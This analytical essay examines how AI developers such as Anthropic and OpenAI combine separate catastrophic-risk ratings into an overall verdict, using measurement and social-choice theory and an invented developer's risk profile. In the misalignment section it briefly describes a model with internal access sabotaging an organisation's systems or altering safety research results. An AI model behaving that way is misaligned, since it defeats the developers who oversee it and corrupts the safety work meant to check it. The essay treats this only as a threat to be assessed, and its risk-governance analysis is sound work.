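# Combining biological, cyber, autonomy and misalignment risks into one overall judgment

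## What an overall verdict on catastrophic AI risk has to combine

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, assess whether their own systems could contribute to a catastrophe. They usually assess one kind of catastrophe at a time. Testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen takes different experts and experiments from testing whether it can break into a computer network. A risk domain is a class of catastrophic risk that a company assesses separately.

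For several purposes, people want an overall verdict, a single statement about the total risk such as "the risk from this company's systems is low" or "the risk is acceptable". The profile is the full list of uncombined ratings, one per domain. An aggregation rule is a stated procedure for getting from these separate findings to the verdict. A company could use the worst domain's rating, average the ratings, convert everything to expected harm, borrow a method from insurers, or ask experienced people for a judgment. These procedures can give different verdicts for the same profile.

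### The four domains

For biological and chemical weapons, the concern is that a model gives users knowledge or guidance they lacked. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, sets two thresholds for these weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use known kinds of weapons. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist (Anthropic supposes there are some hundreds) to develop a new weapon with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

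Cyber risk comes from models that find weaknesses in software or carry out the steps of an intrusion for someone who means harm. According to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), models writing attack code in bulk are a smaller risk than the use of models throughout an attack, which now lets criminals with few resources work faster and against more targets. Many commentators worry most about the bulk writing of code.

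Autonomy means AI systems doing long tasks without people, including AI research itself. Anthropic counts its threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research is plausibly the reason. Almost all of the feared damage is indirect, because the company worries that faster AI research could make all the other threats develop very quickly.

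Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. The form that most concerns Anthropic in its February 2026 *Risk Report* is sabotage, in which a model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. For instance, the model could alter the results of safety research.

Companies categorize these risks differently. Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for cyber attack, which the company tracks through its threat intelligence research instead. OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic also treats misalignment as part of autonomy, listing "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" as "Autonomy threat model 1" in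 the contents of the August 2026 edition of its *Risk Report* (2026). The February edition also has four categories, but two are about biological and chemical weapons and none is about cyber attack. A company that splits biology in two gives it two entries in the profile, which affects the result of any rule that counts or averages entries.

### Who asks for one verdict

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from February, introduced Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. For each threat, Anthropic commits to analysing the residual risk, meaning the risk left after its safeguards, and to discussing whether its models have crossed the relevant thresholds. The next commitment reads, in full, "We will provide an overall risk assessment." The policy gives no method or scale for this assessment and does not define "overall".

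The sentence has remained in every revision since and is unchanged in version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as current on its policy page on December 2, 2026. According to Anthropic's version history, the updates up to May dealt with other matters, such as the thresholds for automated research and new weapons and the choice of outside reviewers. The lack of further detail fits the company's general approach. Anthropic writes in the policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and that it prefers to ask for strong arguments. So far it has reached its published verdicts by judgment.

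European regulation goes further. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it calls models with "systemic risk", and a voluntary Code of Practice offers one way to meet them. The Code's chapter on these models is available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The experts who chaired its drafting assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Under Measure 4.1, a company that signs the Code must define tiers for each risk it has identified, describe how it will use them to determine whether each risk "and the overall systemic risk are acceptable", and justify why that use ensures acceptability.

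In effect, that requires a company to have an aggregation rule and give reasons for it. The company chooses the rule, and the measure sets no tier or criterion for the overall risk. The separate estimates can also be in different formats. Measure 3.4 allows a word such as "moderate", a pair of words for probability and impact, or a range of percentages set against a range of euros. A company could therefore comply fully and still have a word for one domain and a sum of money for another. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave August 2, 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce the underlying obligations, with powers that include recalling a model.

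"Overall" also has a different scope in the two documents. Signatories to the Code assess the risks from a particular model, while Anthropic's reports cover the company's activities as a whole, including models it runs only internally. Here, the overall verdict has the wider scope and covers the total catastrophic risk from a developer's systems.

### What the verdict is for

The most familiar use of an overall verdict is deciding whether to release a model. Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, a signatory may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess again. A single domain can settle this yes-or-no decision without a combined total, as cyber did for the timing of Astra.

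Deciding whether to continue developing AI at all requires weighing the total risk against the benefits. Anthropic commits to explaining in each Risk Report whether the benefits of its work justify the risks it has identified. The benefits are an amount, however vague, so the risks must be expressed as an amount too. Knowing which domain is worst does not help much, because three moderate risks could together outweigh a benefit that exceeds any one of them.

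Boards are the next audience. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on a Risk Report and then pass it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. The board and the trust must give explicit approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' systems pose similar risks anyway. Directors have limited time and mostly lack technical training, so a short verdict suits them, but they can't question a bare "low" without knowing what drives it. They also need to know whether the verdict has changed since the last report, so the rule for combining the risks has to stay the same between reports.

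Dividing safety effort between domains differs from the other decisions because the overall total is almost useless for it. Measure 8.2 of the Code makes management responsible for overseeing how people, money, information and computing power reach the staff who manage these risks. To do this, management needs to know how much each domain's risk would fall with one more team or one more month of work. A fairly small risk that takes little work to reduce can deserve the next hire ahead of a larger one that nobody knows how to reduce. Anthropic considers something similar when it chooses which threats to concentrate on. Alongside likelihood and damage, it looks at whether work on one threat would help with others and how hard it is to get early warning.

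A company could therefore have good reason to use one aggregation rule for releases and another for its annual assessment. But a verdict produced for one purpose can mislead readers when someone quotes it for another.

### Why the findings share no unit

An overall verdict has to combine different kinds of harm, so somebody has to decide how much of one equals a given amount of another. A biological attack kills people. A cyber attack mostly costs money, though one on a hospital or a power grid can also kill. A misaligned model might leave people unable to correct or switch off the systems they depend on. Under automated research, Anthropic lists disruption of the balance of power within and between nations.

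Rules that list several harms side by side can leave open how severe each is relative to the others. Signatories to the Code must report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that their model was involved, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and a death within ten. These deadlines presumably reflect how quickly the authorities need to act, and they don't imply that a power cut is worse than a death.

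The probabilities also rest on different kinds of evidence. For cyber attacks there are incidents to count, and Anthropic's threat intelligence team describes cases from December 2025 through August 2026. For biological weapons there was almost no public evidence until recently. *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement in September that no company had yet publicly shared evidence of possible misuse of its platform for that purpose. Any probability for misalignment comes from argument. In its August report, Anthropic supports the claim that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" with four lines of evidence, two pointing to "unlikely" and two to "somewhat unlikely". A 1% estimate based on a chain of such judgments is less stable than one based on a record of incidents, because one new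 finding could change it by a factor of ten. The cyber estimate is uncertain too, because the recorded incidents are ordinary crimes and the chance of a catastrophic attack has to be extrapolated from them.

Findings also differ in what they measure. Some concern what a model can do, and others concern what will happen in the world, which also depends on safeguards, attackers' motives and luck. The Code includes both kinds, since signatories define tiers by capabilities, with risk estimates as an optional addition, and separately estimate the probability and severity of harm.

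Capability and risk can diverge within a single domain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers only automated research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true because the threshold concerns capability rather than risk. However, a profile that based its autonomy rating on the threshold would look more alarming than one that based it on the risk.

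Capability tests can also stop registering improvements. Axios quotes Anthropic as saying this had happened with its most concrete task-based tests, leaving it less confident about an unreleased model, "Model 2", than it had been in earlier reports. If this happens in one domain but not another, both may be rated 2 even though one rating is based on a low measurement and the other on a belief that the level is low.

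### An invented developer

We can compare the aggregation rules by applying them all to the same case. The developer and all the numbers in the table below are invented. The developer's experts rate each domain as 1 (very low), 2 (low), 3 (moderate), 4 (high) or 5 (critical).

| Domain | Rating | Chance in a year | Harm if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 3 | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 1 million deaths |
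| Cyber | 4 | 5% (1 in 20) | $20 billion |
| Autonomy | 2 | 2% (1 in 50) | No direct harm; triples the chance of the other three that year |
| Misalignment | 2 | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 1 billion deaths |

All the figures describe residual risk. The chances of the biological, cyber and misalignment events apply to a year in which the autonomy event does not occur. If it does occur, they rise to 0.3%, 15% and 0.003%, respectively. Autonomy is an amplifier, a risk that causes harm mainly by making other risks more likely or more severe. The table contains no other link between the domains. Each event happens at most once a year.

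This example makes two simplifications. It measures each direct harm in only one unit, so the cyber attack kills nobody and the pandemic has no economic cost, which is false of any real pandemic. It also gives each probability as a single number with no range. A real assessor might be able to defend a range for the 5%, but few people would want to defend 0.001% over 0.01%.

The ratings represent what expert teams might write after each reviews the test results and safeguards in its own domain. They are not calculated from the other two columns, and the order of the domains changes with the column. Cyber has the highest rating, followed by biological, with autonomy and misalignment tied below them. Autonomy rises to second when the domains are ranked by chance, and misalignment falls to last. The number of deaths for misalignment is a thousand times that for biological, although misalignment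 has the lower rating.

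## What must be comparable before risks can be combined

The invented developer's table contains several kinds of number, such as a rating of 4, a chance of 5% and a loss of $20 billion. Adding two losses makes sense, but adding two ratings may not. Before choosing an aggregation rule, the developer has to work out what its numbers mean within each domain, and then whether numbers from different domains can be compared.

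### Three kinds of scale

The psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted measurement scales by how much information their numbers carry. On an ordinal scale, only the order counts. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* lists the hardness of minerals as an example. A higher number means a harder mineral, but the numbers don't show how much harder. An interval scale has equal steps and an arbitrary zero, as with temperature in Celsius. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same as the rise from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as length, has equal steps and a true zero, so a two-metre plank is twice as long as a one-metre plank.

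The scales differ in which changes to the numbers lose no information. On a ratio scale, one can multiply every number by the same positive constant, as in converting inches to centimetres. On an interval scale, one can also add a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. On an ordinal scale, one can renumber in any way that keeps the order. According to *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), Stevens argued that people should use only statistics that don't depend on which of these equivalent sets of numbers they choose.

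"Low, moderate, high" is an ordinal scale, so the gap between low and moderate need not equal the gap between moderate and high. The developer numbers its grades 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, but 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 would express the same findings. Suppose a new safeguard lowers cyber from grade 4 to grade 3 while autonomy rises from grade 2 to grade 3. With the developer's numbering, the four ratings add up to 11 both before and after. With the second numbering, the total falls from 16 to 14, and with the third it rises from 27 to 29.

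The other columns of the table have a stronger basis for combination. Nebel's *Extensive measurement in social choice* describes the standard way to build a ratio scale, which is to compare objects that can be joined so that their sizes add, like rods laid end to end. Deaths and dollars add in this way, but no known rule combines two moderate risks into a high one.

### Comparing levels and comparing steps

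Even a perfect scale within each domain leaves open how the domains relate. Comparing levels means asking whether "high" in cyber is as bad as "high" in biology. Comparing steps means asking whether moving from moderate to high matters equally in both. If C(x) is how bad the cyber risk is under plan x, and B(x) is the same for biological risk, a comparison of levels has the form C(x) ≥ B(y). A comparison of steps has the form

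(C(x) − C(y)) / (B(z) − B(w)) = 2,

or some other number, so that one change in cyber matters twice as much as another change in biology.

Changes can be comparable between people even when levels are not. One degree Celsius is the same size as one kelvin, but the two scales have different zeros. Someone with a Celsius thermometer in one room and a kelvin thermometer in another, who didn't know how far apart the zeros were, could tell which room had warmed more but not which was warmer.

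Conversely, suppose the developer's four teams agree on what each grade means, so that a 4 is equally bad for every risk. They still can't say whether the fall in cyber from 4 to 3 outweighs the rise in autonomy from 2 to 3, because those steps are on different parts of the scale and may not be the same size.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* adds a less demanding comparison, in which each item only has to be placed above or below a fixed line. The line could separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones.

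Giving risk levels the same names in every domain doesn't make them comparable. The encyclopedia raises this problem for voters who grade candidates. Some grade more strictly, so an A from one may mean no more than a B from another. Cyber experts who see attacks every month may well use "high" differently from biologists who have never seen the event they are rating. The EU's Code of Practice has companies define tiers separately for each risk, so two tiers with the same name need not be equally bad.

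### What happens when nothing is comparable

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about combining voters' rankings of candidates into one overall ranking. The philosopher Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, applied it to scientists who judge theories by several criteria, such as accuracy and simplicity, with the criteria in place of the voters. Risk domains can take the same place. Imagine that the developer has several release plans, each with its own profile, and that each domain's team ranks the plans from safest to riskiest. The premises are then:

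- There are at least three plans.
- Ratings are ordinal, and neither their levels nor their steps are comparable across domains.
- The rule must work for any rankings the teams hand in.
- It must rank all the plans, allowing ties but not cycles.
- If every team finds one plan safer than another, that plan must be safer overall.
- The overall order of two plans must depend only on how the teams order those two, wherever they place the others.

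Arrow proved that any rule meeting these conditions gives one domain priority over all the others. If that domain's team finds one plan safer than another, that plan is also ranked safer overall, whatever the other teams found. The other domains can affect the order of two plans only when that team finds them equally safe.

Majority voting among the domains is a natural rule, but it can fail to identify a safest plan. Suppose the biological team ranks three plans A, B, C from safest to riskiest, the cyber team ranks them B, C, A, the misalignment team ranks them C, A, B, and the autonomy team finds no difference. By two teams to one, A is judged safer than B, B safer than C, and C safer than A, so every plan loses to one of the others.

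An example with two domains shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the biological team finds A safer than B, the cyber team finds the opposite, and the rule ranks A as safer. Because rankings of other plans cannot affect this comparison, the rule must favor A whenever the teams split this way. If the biological team then ranks the plans A, B, C from safest to least safe and the cyber team ranks them B, C, A, the rule must rank A above B because of that split, and B above C because both teams agree. It must therefore rank A above C, although only the biological team does. Repeating the argument gives biology priority on every other pair. Similar steps lead to a contradiction if the rule declares A and B tied. With four domains the proof is longer but the result is the same.

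Better measurement within each domain doesn't solve this problem. Sen showed that Arrow's impossibility result still holds when interval scales replace the rankings, as long as the scales can't be compared with one another. A developer with precise test scores for cyber and biology would be in the same position as one with rough grades.

A developer that wants to use one rule from report to report has to choose it before it knows the findings, so the rule has to handle rankings nobody has seen yet. The premise that the rule must handle any rankings still looks the easiest to reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) reports an objection by the philosopher Susan Hurley, who argued that a moral criterion, unlike a person, can rank given options in only one way. The same could be true of the biological risk of a given plan, but the developer would still have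 to choose the rule before learning that ranking. The objection would be stronger if more capable models were always riskier in every domain, because the teams would then agree and their rankings would be easy to combine. That seems unlikely to hold for long, because safeguards differ between domains.

The developer could also drop the last premise by giving each plan points for its place in every team's ranking and adding them up. The encyclopedia illustrates this method with three voters and four candidates, treated here as teams and plans. One team ranks the plans A, B, C, D and the other two rank them B, A, C, D. With four points for first place and one for last, B beats A by 11 to 10. If the first team then moves B to the bottom, A wins by 10 to 9, although no team has changed which of the two it ranks higher. Management could therefore influence which of two plans looks safer by choosing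 which other plans to put on the list.

A similar problem can arise within a single domain. Stegenga (2011), in *An impossibility theorem for amalgamating evidence*, proved a comparable result for combining different kinds of evidence about one hypothesis. Lehtinen (2013), in *On the Impossibility of Amalgamating Evidence*, objected that combining evidence differs from voting in relevant ways and that the theorem draws attention to irrelevant issues. For evidence, at least, the problem has a known solution. Okasha points out that Bayesians multiply a hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and both are on the same fixed scale from 0 to 1. A misalignment team could combine its findings this way, but probabilities alone are not enough across domains, because the harms differ in size and kind.

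### How each rule gets around the theorem

Dominance requires no comparison between domains. It ranks one profile as riskier than another if it is at least as bad in every domain and worse in at least one. Many pairs of profiles stay unranked as a result. With five grades and four domains, there are 624 possible profiles besides the developer's own. Of these, 95 are worse by dominance and 47 are better, which leaves 482 that dominance can't rank against the developer's. Dominance can therefore sometimes show that risk has risen since the last report, but usually it can't.

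The other rules rank every profile, but they use more information to do so. The economist Amartya Sen took this approach, and Okasha argues that it can work for scientific theories too. Stegenga disputes this in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, a reply with the same main title as Okasha's paper. Okasha concedes that it sounds odd to call one theory's accuracy less than another's simplicity. Risks from different domains seem easier to compare, since they all concern harm. The claim that a critical cyber risk is worse than a moderate biological one makes sense, even if experts disagree about it.

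Counting the domains past a line requires only that the line mean the same thing in each domain. If the developer treats 4 and above as unacceptable, only cyber, at 4, is past the line. The count would still be one if cyber rose to 5.

The worst-domain rule sets the overall rating equal to the highest rating in any domain, so each level must mean about the same severity in every domain. If the cyber team grades harshly, its 4 might be about as bad as a biological 2. With cyber rated 4 and biology rated 3, biology would then be the worst domain, but the overall rating would be 4 because of the cyber team's harsh grading.

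A weighted score is an average of the domain ratings, each multiplied by a weight, and it requires steps to be comparable across domains. Giving cyber twice the weight of biology treats one step in cyber as equal to two in biology. The developer must also assume that the steps within a domain are equal, which ordinal ratings don't establish. The developer doesn't need comparable levels just to rank profiles, because if the cyber team graded everything one step too high, every score would rise by the same amount and the order would stay the same. But to call a score of 2.75 "low" or "moderate", the developer has to decide what that score means.

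Expected harm is the probability of each harm times its size, summed over all harms. Calculating it requires a common unit, and therefore the developer's exchange rate between kinds of harm, such as dollars per death. It also requires a zero that means no harm, because moving the zero would change each product of probability and size by a different amount. Insurers' methods, which start from losses in money, also need a common unit.

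Multiplying the harms avoids the need for an exchange rate between deaths and dollars. Suppose plan A carries 1,000 expected deaths and $1 billion in expected losses, and plan B carries 500 deaths and $3 billion. The products are 1,000 and 1,500, so B ranks as riskier. Switching from dollars to euros multiplies both products by the same number and can't change their order. Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, proved that products of this kind, with each quantity raised to some power, are the only continuous rules that always prefer an option that is better on every quantity, when every quantity has its own ratio scale and none is negative. Only percentage changes have to be comparable, and the powers determine how much a 10% rise in deaths counts against a 10% rise in dollar losses.

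When harms are multiplied, a plan with no expected deaths and $1 trillion in losses scores zero, the same as a plan with no harm at all. Negative values are worse, because a single domain must then again decide the overall judgment. *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel, 2023) gives a simpler proof of this result. A developer could easily end up with negative values if it measured cyber harm relative to what would have happened without its model, and the model reduced that harm by helping defenders repair software.

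| Rule | What must be comparable across domains | What the developer must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Nothing | Nothing, but many profiles stay unranked |
| Counting domains past a line | The meaning of the line | Where does unacceptable risk begin in each domain? |
| Worst-domain rule | Levels | Is a 4 in cyber worse than a 3 in biology? |
| Weighted score | Steps | How many steps in biology equal one in cyber? |
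| Product of harms | Percentage changes, with a true zero in each domain | How much does 10% more deaths count against 10% more dollars? |
| Expected harm | Amounts in one unit, with a true zero | How many dollars equal one death? |
| Insurers' methods | Losses in money | What is each kind of harm worth in money? |

### Harms without a common unit

Two harms can be comparable even if they have no common unit of value. In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, the philosopher Ruth Chang calls two things incommensurable if no single unit can measure the value of both, and incomparable if no relation such as better, worse or equally good holds between them. Incomparable things are always incommensurable, but the reverse is not true. Someone who refuses to put a price on a death can still judge that a pandemic that kills a million people is worse than a cyber attack that costs $10,000.

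Chang also insists that things can be compared only in some respect. Apples are worse than oranges for preventing scurvy, but neither is simply worse. An overall judgment could compare the domains by lives lost or by lasting damage to people's ability to govern themselves, and they might rank differently on each. Anthropic's policy doesn't define "overall", so it leaves open which respect to use.

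If the harms are incommensurable, the expected-harm rule faces the most difficulty. Chang thinks cost-benefit analysis would then be a crude heuristic at best. The worst-domain rule could still work, because it only needs levels that can be compared across domains.

Some comparisons may resist any rule that gives each profile a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes a test called the small-improvement argument. Suppose the developer can't say whether its cyber risk or its misalignment risk is worse. If the two were equally bad, adding $1 million to the cyber loss would make cyber worse. If the developer still can't say which is worse, they weren't equal. The entry calls two things "incommensurable" when neither is better and they aren't equally good, which is a narrower use of the word than Chang's. Chang would allow that the two risks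 are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Others attribute such cases to vague language or missing knowledge. On any of these views, a score that puts one risk slightly above the other is more precise than the developer's actual judgment.

### What a release decision reveals

A company that releases a model has arguably already compared the domains, even if it thinks they lack a common unit. Chang argues that a choice can be justified only if the options are comparable, so a company that claims good reasons for a release can't also claim that releasing and withholding are incomparable. But Sen's account of choice requires only that the chosen option be no worse than the others, so a release may show only that the company didn't judge withholding to be better.

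Even on the stronger reading, the company's choice shows only how it ranks releasing the model, with its whole risk profile and all its benefits, against holding it back. It doesn't show how much cyber risk the company would accept for a given reduction in biological risk.

A choice between safeguards reveals more about how a developer weighs deaths against financial losses. Leaving aside the autonomy event, suppose the developer can adopt only one of two measures. The first halves the chance of the biological event from 0.1% to 0.05%, which prevents 500 expected deaths. The second cuts the chance of the cyber event from 5% to 4%, which prevents $200 million in expected losses. If the developer picks the first in order to prevent the most expected harm, it is treating a death as at least as bad as a loss of $400,000. That is only a minimum, and the developer's actual figure could be $500,000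 or $50 million. Further choices might narrow the range, or they might be inconsistent, in which case no exchange rate fits them all.

Deciding case by case has its own drawback, because decisions that each seem defensible can together make things worse on every measure. Suppose the developer starts with 1,000 expected deaths and $1 billion in expected losses. In March it moves to a plan with 600 deaths and $1.5 billion, judging neither plan worse. In June it moves to one with 1,050 deaths and $1.1 billion, again judging neither worse. It now has more expected deaths and larger expected losses than it started with. The philosopher John Broome argues that in such cases the first choice should count against the later switch, unless the chooser is willing to disown it. For the developer, this means recording in March what it gave up and why, so that whoever decides in June knows what they would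 be disowning.

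## Taking the worst domain as the overall rating

The worst-domain rule needs only comparable levels. As a formula, it is:

overall rating = max(biological, cyber, autonomy, misalignment)

For the invented developer this gives max(3, 4, 2, 2) = 4, or "high", and the cyber rating alone determines that result. The chances and harms in the developer's table affect the result only where the expert teams considered them when choosing their ratings.

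A company can apply this rule without publishing an overall rating. Releasing a model only when every domain is rated 3 or below is the same as releasing it only when the highest rating is 3 or below. The invented developer would fail this test because its cyber rating is above 3. Of the 625 possible profiles, 81 would pass.

### OpenAI's frameworks from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's first framework for catastrophic risk, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), came close to this rule. It covered four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI planned to rate each one low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards. It could deploy only models with a "post-mitigation score" of medium or below, and could continue developing only those at high or below.

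OpenAI never explains in the framework how four ratings become one score, but the worst-domain rule fits the text best. OpenAI restates the deployment limit as applying when risk reaches high "in any of the considered categories", and says its commitments take effect when any category gets worse. The newsletter article *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* gives the same interpretation, describing a model's score as its highest risk level in any category.

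Before developing a critical-risk model further, OpenAI had to bring "the overall post-mitigation risk" back to high or below. This could mean a total across the categories, but in the sample scorecard "overall" seems to mean "once safeguards are counted". OpenAI filled in the scorecard's column "Determine overall risk level after mitigations are in place" separately for each category and included no row for a total.

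OpenAI published an overall rating for its model o3-mini in January 2025. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal review body, recommended classifying the model as "Medium risk overall" (*o3-mini System Card*, 2025). The model scored medium for persuasion, CBRN and autonomy, and low for cybersecurity. The worst-domain rule gives medium for these scores, but so do the median and the average. If low counts as 1 and medium as 2, the median is 2 and the average is 1.75, which rounds to 2. A model with one medium and three lows would have been a better test, because only the worst-domain rule, of these three, would have rated it medium.

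Three months later, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the low and medium levels and kept High and Critical, both defined by what a model can do. The company now tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and it moved persuasion out of the framework. Capabilities Reports replaced the scorecard, and separate Safeguards Reports covered the protections. OpenAI could release a High model if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. The *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development.

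The release decision therefore became a series of yes-or-no findings, one for each risk, and a single "no" blocks release. This is still a worst-domain rule, but on a scale with two levels. The change removed some information. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a LessWrong forum post, considers the argument that the lower levels did nothing, since OpenAI was willing to release medium-risk models and every capable model would be at least medium. The post responds that the lower levels had helped people compare models. Now a model can become considerably more dangerous with no change in its published level, as long as it stays below High.

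Astra was the first model to raise the question of a Critical rating, the top of the scale. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra and was pausing internal work on the model that didn't meet tighter security requirements. By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level. *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that conclusion, along with the company's judgment that the safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI launched Astra two days later and published *Safety overview* (2026) with it.

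Part of the evidence came from attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyber attacks. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The definition of Critical doesn't determine whether 91.5% is enough, so OpenAI had to judge that separately. Under the 2023 framework, safeguards would have had to bring Astra's rating down to medium. The 2026 announcement contains no rating after safeguards, so it's hard to know whether Astra would have met that requirement.

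OpenAI was revising the framework before Astra's launch. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed a broader approach covering training as well as deployment. The same day, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way and that most of the existing document dated from 2023. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still assessed each of the three tracked categories separately.

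OpenAI has a second document for its legal obligations, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers California's frontier AI law and the EU's Code of Practice. It sets out three tiers each for cyber offense, CBRN and loss of control, but none yet for harmful manipulation. When deciding whether to accept residual risk, OpenAI reviews the tiers "for each systemic risk category" and adds safety margins. It decides whether a model has crossed a threshold partly by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. OpenAI takes both steps one category at a time. The Code also covers overall systemic risk, but OpenAI's description of how it accepts risk has no rule for combining the categories.

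### Is Tier 2 equally bad in two domains?

If OpenAI took the highest tier as its overall rating, Tier 2 would have to mean about the same in every category. The definitions for cyber and for biological and chemical threats make this doubtful.

| | Cyber, Tier 2 | Biological and chemical, Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | Small organizations | Novices with a basic technical background |
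| What the model enables | Attacks on a larger scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
| Compared with | No stated baseline | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 |

Neither definition includes an amount of harm. A small criminal group with automated tools might attack hundreds of companies in a year. A novice who makes a known pathogen might kill many people, or might never spread it. Someone could argue that these are equally bad, but they would have to base the argument on something other than the tier definitions.

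Even threats in the same tier can differ in severity. OpenAI says it prioritizes testing biological capabilities because biological threats could be more severe, yet known biological and known chemical threats are both in Tier 2.

The framework contains one measure of harm that applies to every category. Systemic risk includes the risk that a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. This sets a common minimum for what counts, but it doesn't distinguish an incident with 60 deaths from one with 6 million.

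The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes another difference between levels with the same name. In the 2025 framework, only cyber capabilities trigger safeguards against misalignment, so High in cyber calls for protections that High in biology does not. This is weaker evidence that the levels are unequal, since different threats can need different protections even when they're equally severe.

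OpenAI's tiers work better for gating each category separately than for giving an overall rating. Gating only requires a defensible threshold in each category. To call a model "Tier 3 overall, because of cyber", OpenAI would also have to show that Tier 3 in cyber is worse than Tier 2 in biology.

### Reasons to use the rule

Companies still have good reasons to like the worst-domain rule. The most important is that a low rating in one domain can't offset a high rating in another. If the developer's biological team lowered the biological rating from 3 to 1, the overall rating would still be 4. This makes sense because biological safeguards don't help someone harmed in a cyber attack. The rule also prevents a company from improving its overall rating by adding an easy domain to the list, which it could do if the ratings were averaged.

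Capabilities also improve at different speeds. In 2023, OpenAI gave this as its reason for responding to any single category, and said the approach erred on the side of safety. The approach worked roughly as intended in August 2026, when OpenAI restricted its work on Astra because of cyber risk alone.

The worst-domain rule is also easy to check. Anyone who has the four ratings can work out the overall rating, and each team knows what it has to achieve without waiting for the others. If a board member asks why the overall rating is "high", the answer is the name of the domain that was rated high.

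Taking the worst domain avoids the need to agree on weights, but some of the same disagreement returns when people define the levels. In 2023, a model could reach OpenAI's critical level in cyber by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the top tier requires this only for "many hardened real-world critical systems", which is easier to meet. In biology, a model could reach critical in 2023 by letting anyone create a known threat, but the newer top tier doesn't mention this case. Both changes make cyber more likely to be the worst domain, although OpenAI never gave it a larger weight.

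Rating errors can raise the maximum more easily than they lower it. Suppose all four domains deserve a 3, and each team has an independent 10% chance of grading one step too high. The probability that the overall rating is 4 is then 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If each team instead had a 10% chance of grading one step too low, the overall rating would fall to 2 only if all four made the mistake, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance. This upward bias is acceptable for a safety gate, but it is a nuisance for a board comparing this year's rating with last year's, because an apparent rise may just be one team's mistake. When a single domain is clearly the worst, as cyber is for the invented developer, one team's mistake can also lower the overall rating.

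### What the highest rating leaves out

The profile (3, 4, 2, 2), with one high domain, gets the same overall rating of 4 as (4, 4, 4, 4), where all four domains are high. Of the 625 possible profiles, 175 get this rating.

For the invented developer, biology could worsen from 3 to 4 between two reports, and misalignment from 2 to 4, and the overall rating would stay the same. A reader who saw only "high" in both reports would reasonably assume that little had changed.

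EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities. Astra is also rated High for AI self-improvement, while Sol is below that level. Taking the worst domain makes both models Critical overall, so the overall rating doesn't show that only Astra has reached a threshold for automated AI research.

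The rule gives poor guidance on where to put safety effort. Only work on cyber can lower the developer's overall rating, and only by one step, because biology, rated 3, then becomes the worst domain. Work on misalignment never changes the rating, although the misalignment event in the developer's table would kill a billion people. A manager whose targets depended on the overall rating would have no reason to fund work on misalignment.

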